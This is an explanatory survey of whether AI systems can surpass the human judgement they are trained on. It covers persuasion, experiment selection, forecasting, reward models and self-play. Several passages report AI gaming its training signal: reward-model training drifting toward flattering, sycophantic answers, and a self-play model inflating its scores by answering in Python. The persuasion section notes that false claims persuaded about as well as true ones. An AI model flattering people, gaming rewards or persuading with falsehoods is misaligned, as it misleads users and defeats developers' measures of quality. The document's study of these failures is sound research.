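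For some tasks, human judgement is the correct answer by definition. A sentence means roughly what most speakers take it to mean, and a content moderation decision may count as correct because a senior employee would make it. A model can apply that judgement more consistently than individual people do, but it can't score higher than the judgement itself. When a model gets a superhuman score on a language-comprehension benchmark, it may only have been more consistent than the people tested, or the benchmark may have used experts' answers as the key but compared the model with amateurs.

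## Tasks with no automatic check

A program can't mark a persuasive message, a research plan or a forecast as soon as a model produces it, the way it can mark a competition answer. Someone has to wait for people's reactions or later events, or ask experts to judge. This makes models harder to train on these tasks than on mathematics, so a ceiling set by human data should be easiest to find here. In 2026, language models outperformed experts at persuading people by text and at choosing experiments efficiently. The models roughly matched the best forecasters but were still worse than researchers at judging research proposals.

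### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated it again. Conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. The table shows how far opinions moved, in percentage points, compared with those of people who had chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

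| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All of the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coached round, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The coaching did not significantly improve their results. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

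Much of the AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. These limits also cut its checkable claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and across all the groups, those who made more claims persuaded more. People could barely tell whether a persuader was accurate, and false claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones.

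Models are therefore superhuman at persuading strangers by text, where their speed isn't normally limited, but the study doesn't show that they argue better than experts sentence for sentence. AlphaStar's early wins at StarCraft II raised a similar question about how much of its advantage came from speed rather than strategy.

The AI's advantage also held for charitable donations. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional fundraisers, whose firm had worked for the charity for seven years. Claude raised the average donation by 21 pence, and the fundraisers by 7 pence. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, however, the AI's effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

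### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested one part of scientific judgement, deciding what experiment to run next and what to conclude from it. It used eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. The model under test only described experiments. A separate coding agent, the same in every run, carried them out and reported the results, so the model's own programming skill mattered little. Each run could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip.

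The researchers also recruited 24 experts, who worked through the same coding agent under the same limits, and compared each model with the best human attempt at each task. Their main measure is the compute multiplier:

M = C(expert) / C(model)

C is the computing time the expert and the model each needed to reach the same score. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model 20, M is 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, had an average M of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost about $280 each, compared with about $9,100 for an expert's.

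Each task had about three experts, so this result shows that Opus 5.5 beat good researchers, but not that it beat the best in each field. Still, the trend shows no sign of levelling off at the experts' level. The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, much faster than before. Their final scores relative to the experts', ignoring computing time, have grown more steadily, doubling about every 15 months.

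The experts were still better at telling a real improvement from luck. The best of them measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored any gain smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model check 540 of the models' final submissions for originality. Most tuned or combined published methods, some changed a method's structure, and none contained a wholly new component. The experts' submissions contained none either, so the experiment can't show whether training on human data left the models worse than people at inventing methods.

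TasteVal also has some automatic checks. A program scored each submission, and the model could see its score on practice data. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn tested a variation in which they hid these scores and didn't tell the models how the scoring worked. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop was not statistically significant, and the experts Claude was compared with had seen their scores. Still, the result suggests that much of the models' efficiency depends on having a clear measure of success.

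### Forecasting

Forecasting has a reliable check, but it arrives late. A forecaster gives a probability p that an event will happen. A common way to score this afterwards is the squared error, which is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. If the event's true chance is q, the forecaster's expected score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

A forecaster's expected Brier score is the sum of uncertainty that nobody can remove and the forecaster's own error. For events with a true chance of 70%, a perfect forecaster would average 0.21 and one who says 75% would average 0.2125. Good forecasters' scores are therefore close together, and it takes many questions to separate them. A system might stop improving near the level of the best people because neither has much error left to remove.

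ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have repeatedly been among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July 2026. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. It also scored higher than the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets. These questions often concern one-off events, so answering them takes more judgement than extending a series of past data.

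The human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute had to estimate how superforecasters would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving systems with human forecasts from a single point in time. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute also acknowledges that the comparison grows less reliable over time.

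A further problem is that forecasters on ForecastBench can see the market's current price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the benchmark's entrants scored worse than the price they were shown and that none reliably beat it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. A price combines many traders' opinions, so it is close to the average of everyone's answers in Cunningham's medium grade. On these questions, people and machines have both reached that level without clearly passing it.

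The forecasting site Metaculus has compared AI systems and people more directly by giving AI systems and ten professional forecasters the same new questions. It combines the professionals' forecasts into one team forecast and those of the top ten bots into another. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Tournament | Bot team's score |
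|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The last two results are too close to zero to show that either team was better. The best individual people may still be ahead. Metaculus reports that nine of the ten professionals outscored every bot in spring 2026, when both teams answered the same 99 questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that only four did by summer. Adding more bots to the team lowered its score, from −0.3 for the top ten to −12.1 for all 274.

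Other contests show similar results. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August 2026, a bot led the summer Metaculus Cup and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with one of the AI forecasting companies, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thinks AI now equals or beats them on ordinary questions but that conditional questions remain an open challenge. One such question is how much an election victory for one party would change the chance of a stock market crash.

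### Judging research proposals

Models do worse when the test is whether they judge ideas the way researchers do. Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety experiments, keeping pairs where experienced researchers tended to agree on which was better. Other researchers agree with the benchmark's answers about 77% of the time, and Claude Fable 5 agreed about 60% of the time (guessing would give 50%). With 92 pairs, the model's margin of error is about ten points, so it was clearly behind the researchers and may have been little better than chance.

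*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals using only papers available up to a date in 2025. It then compared the proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models often chose similar broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

Both tests measure agreement with people, so neither could show that a model judges research better than people do. But the models' low scores probably reflect a weakness, since a system with better judgement than researchers should usually be able to notice the same things they do. Models did better on TasteVal partly because they had a set problem and learned from each experiment, while the models in these two tests had to judge ideas before anyone had tried them.

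### Preferences, rubrics and later outcomes

Developers most often replace an automatic check with people's comparisons of pairs of answers. A network called a reward model learns to give each answer a score r that fits their choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

This is the Elo formula in different units. Reinforcement learning on these scores usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, as piKL did in Diplomacy.

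Suppose a model writes good answers 20% of the time, poor ones 79% of the time, and poor but flattering ones 1% of the time. Raters prefer a good answer to a plain poor one 80% of the time, but they prefer a flattering answer to a good one 60% of the time. If the reward model learns these preferences exactly, piKL's formula gives the following results for different penalty weights λ:

| Penalty weight λ | Good | Poor but flattering | Plain poor |
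|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 1% | 79% |
| 1 | 48% | 4% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 74% | 8% | 18% |
| 0.2 | 72% | 27% | Under 1% |
| 0.1 | 26% | 74% | Under 1% |

Moderate training raises the share of good answers to 74%, which may well be higher than the raters could reach writing the answers themselves. But stronger training replaces most of the good answers with flattery.

*Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) found this rise and fall in practice. People preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones, but when the researchers trained versions harder against the reward model, its predicted ratings kept rising while people liked the summaries less.

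Sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, is also a risk. Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, found that substance influenced people's choices about 2.5 times as much as style, and that people did not favor longer answers. However, pooling everyone's preferences still rewarded sycophancy and inflated that reward to more than double its true size.

A rubric is a list, written by experts, of what a good answer should contain, and a language model checks each point. For *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025), 262 physicians helped write about 48,000 criteria for 5,000 conversations about health. Physicians could improve on answers from September 2024 models, but on average they couldn't improve on those from April 2025 models. In this kind of writing, the newer models had met standards that physicians set and found hard to exceed. This doesn't mean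 the models are better doctors, since physicians rarely write answers of this kind and an answer can score well by covering many points. A good point that the rubric's writers missed also earns no credit.

Developers can base rewards on real outcomes instead of anyone's opinion. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to train a 14-billion-parameter model on prediction-market questions. The model matched the accuracy of OpenAI's much larger o1, and its probabilities were closer to how often events happened. Such rewards are hard to earn through flattery, but they are slow and noisy. When an event with a 10% chance happens, a forecast that overstated its chance earns more than an accurate one. Questions that have already been resolved give quicker feedback, but they are useful only if the model hasn't been exposed to the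 answers.

### Self-play with language models

Game programs avoided the shortage of good examples by playing themselves, and researchers have tried the same with language models. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025), one model both invented programming problems and solved them. It might write a short program and an input, for example, and then have to predict the output. Running the program gave the correct answer. The reward for inventing a problem was

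r = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and 0 otherwise

where s is the share of attempts that solved it. A problem solved in one of eight attempts earned 0.875, one solved in seven earned 0.125, and one that was impossible or always solved earned nothing. The model therefore kept looking for problems at the edge of its ability. It outperformed similar models that had trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people. But it started from a base model that had learned from human text and code, and it could only invent problems that a computer could check.

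*R-Zero* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model without an outside check on its answers. One copy of the model invented mathematics problems, and another learned to solve them by treating its own most common answer to each problem as correct. The solver improved, but as the problems became harder over three rounds, the share of these answers that were actually correct fell from 79% to 63%. When the most common answer was wrong, it still went into the training data as correct.

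*Language Self-Play* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tried the approach on general instructions, which have no single correct answer. One model wrote requests that were hard for it to answer well and then answered them, and a reward model scored the answers. The model improved about as much as it did when trained on requests from people. But the reward model had been trained on human preferences, so the measure of improvement still came from human judgement. In some runs, the model learned to raise its scores by answering most requests in Python, even when code didn't help. To keep the exchanges useful, the researchers added a score for the quality of each exchange as a whole.

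Negotiation games can be scored automatically, because the rules can set how much each deal is worth to each player. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) had copies of a model divide up items and trained it on its more successful conversations. Its scores rose at least 14-fold in self-play and between 2.5- and 6-fold with people. The smaller gain with people fits the Diplomacy results. The ratios are large partly because the model started out very weak, so they show that self-play can teach a model to negotiate competently, but not that it can produce an expert.

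### The case for learning from experience

Silver and Sutton don't think better human judgement is a lasting solution. They want systems to learn mainly from the results of their own actions, over months or years instead of single conversations. A health assistant might earn rewards based on a user's heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor might earn them from exam results. A network would combine such measurements according to what the user wanted. It would adjust the combination if the user was unhappy with the results, so a small amount of human feedback could guide a lot of learning from experience.

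They also argue that a system trained to copy human reasoning 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got beyond each way of thinking by testing ideas against the world. Without such tests, Silver and Sutton argue, even a very capable system would become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge." They expect that the system would also soon outgrow any fixed method of generating artificial training data.

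Ineffable Intelligence, Silver's company, and Oak Lab are betting on this view. Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). Three of its new cofounders worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which is an awkward precedent because its training relied heavily on human games.

### The case that progress slows but continues

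By contrast, *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that a shortage of good data would not stop an intelligence explosion. In this process, AI systems do AI research and produce better systems, which speed up the research.

It uses "human-quality ceiling" to mean roughly the best training data that developers can get from human experts or from things people have built. One example is a recording of an expert designing an experiment step by step. Developers can approach this ceiling by filtering out bad data and paying specialists for demonstrations. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for this purpose. To go beyond the ceiling, AI systems would have to make better examples themselves, perhaps by thinking about a problem for much longer than usual and then training a new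 model to reach the same answer quickly. AlphaGo Zero improved through a similar loop.

Forethought expects this to be harder than collecting what experts already know, so progress should slow at the ceiling. But it argues that the extra difficulty would be about the same at every later stage, so progress would slow only once. Suppose three successive improvements would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and progress still accelerates.

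The conclusion depends on the penalty staying constant. If it doubled each time, from 1.5 to 3 to 6, every improvement would take 18 months and there would be no acceleration. Forethought gives reasons for expecting a constant penalty but hasn't measured it. Forethought also assumes that it is easier to set a hard problem and check the answer than to solve it. That is true of much mathematics and programming, but *R-Zero* shows what can happen when a system can't check its answers reliably.

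Forethought also describes a "paradigm tax". Models understand current AI methods well partly because people have written millions of articles, tutorials and programs about them. When AI systems invent a new method, no such material will exist, and today's models learn poorly from a few examples. AI systems could write the material themselves, but this would take time and computation. Forethought would be surprised if these problems together made an intelligence explosion take more than twice as long.

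### Evidence that could separate the two views

Both sides expect human data to run short, and Forethought counts reinforcement learning as one way around the shortage. But the two sides disagree about whether a system can produce its own better data mostly by thinking, or needs a constant supply of evidence from the world. Mathematics can't settle this, because a proof checker provides reliable evidence without any contact with the world.

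The persuasion result is hard to explain under a strict version of Silver and Sutton's view. Hackenburg and colleagues gave general-purpose models written instructions without training them on people's reactions, and the models still beat every group of experts. But speed explains much of that result, and the models may have learned something relevant from earlier training on human preferences. Silver and Sutton could also point to the research proposals, where models judged untested ideas and did badly, and to TasteVal, where models did better when they had experimental results to learn from. Hiding the scores from the models probably removed some of that advantage, as Silver and Sutton's view would predict.

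TasteVal also gives some support to Forethought's suggestion that the effect of the ceiling may be small, because the leading models passed the expert baseline without an obvious slowdown. Forethought notes that data quality has been approaching the ceiling in many areas for some time, and that the lack of a slowdown there would be evidence of a small effect. However, only a few models have passed the experts so far, and this evidence doesn't show what data their developers used.

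A direct test would train two copies of a model with equal computation on a task such as designing experiments. One copy would learn from problems it made up and judged itself, and the other from the results of real experiments. If the first stopped improving when it was about as good as the people whose judgements it had learned, while the second kept improving, Silver and Sutton would be right about that task. If the first passed the experts and kept improving, but more slowly than before, the result would favour Forethought. Researchers would need to score both copies on new experiments, because judges might not recognise an idea better than their own.

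Existing benchmarks could provide part of the answer. Jaffe and Sherburn could repeat their test with scores hidden from both models and experts to see which depend on them more. Forecasters could test whether a system trained on its own reasoning can reliably beat market prices, or whether only systems trained on outcomes can. Researchers could measure the paradigm tax by giving models a programming language or AI method that no human had written about and tracking how much practice they needed to use it as well as a familiar one.
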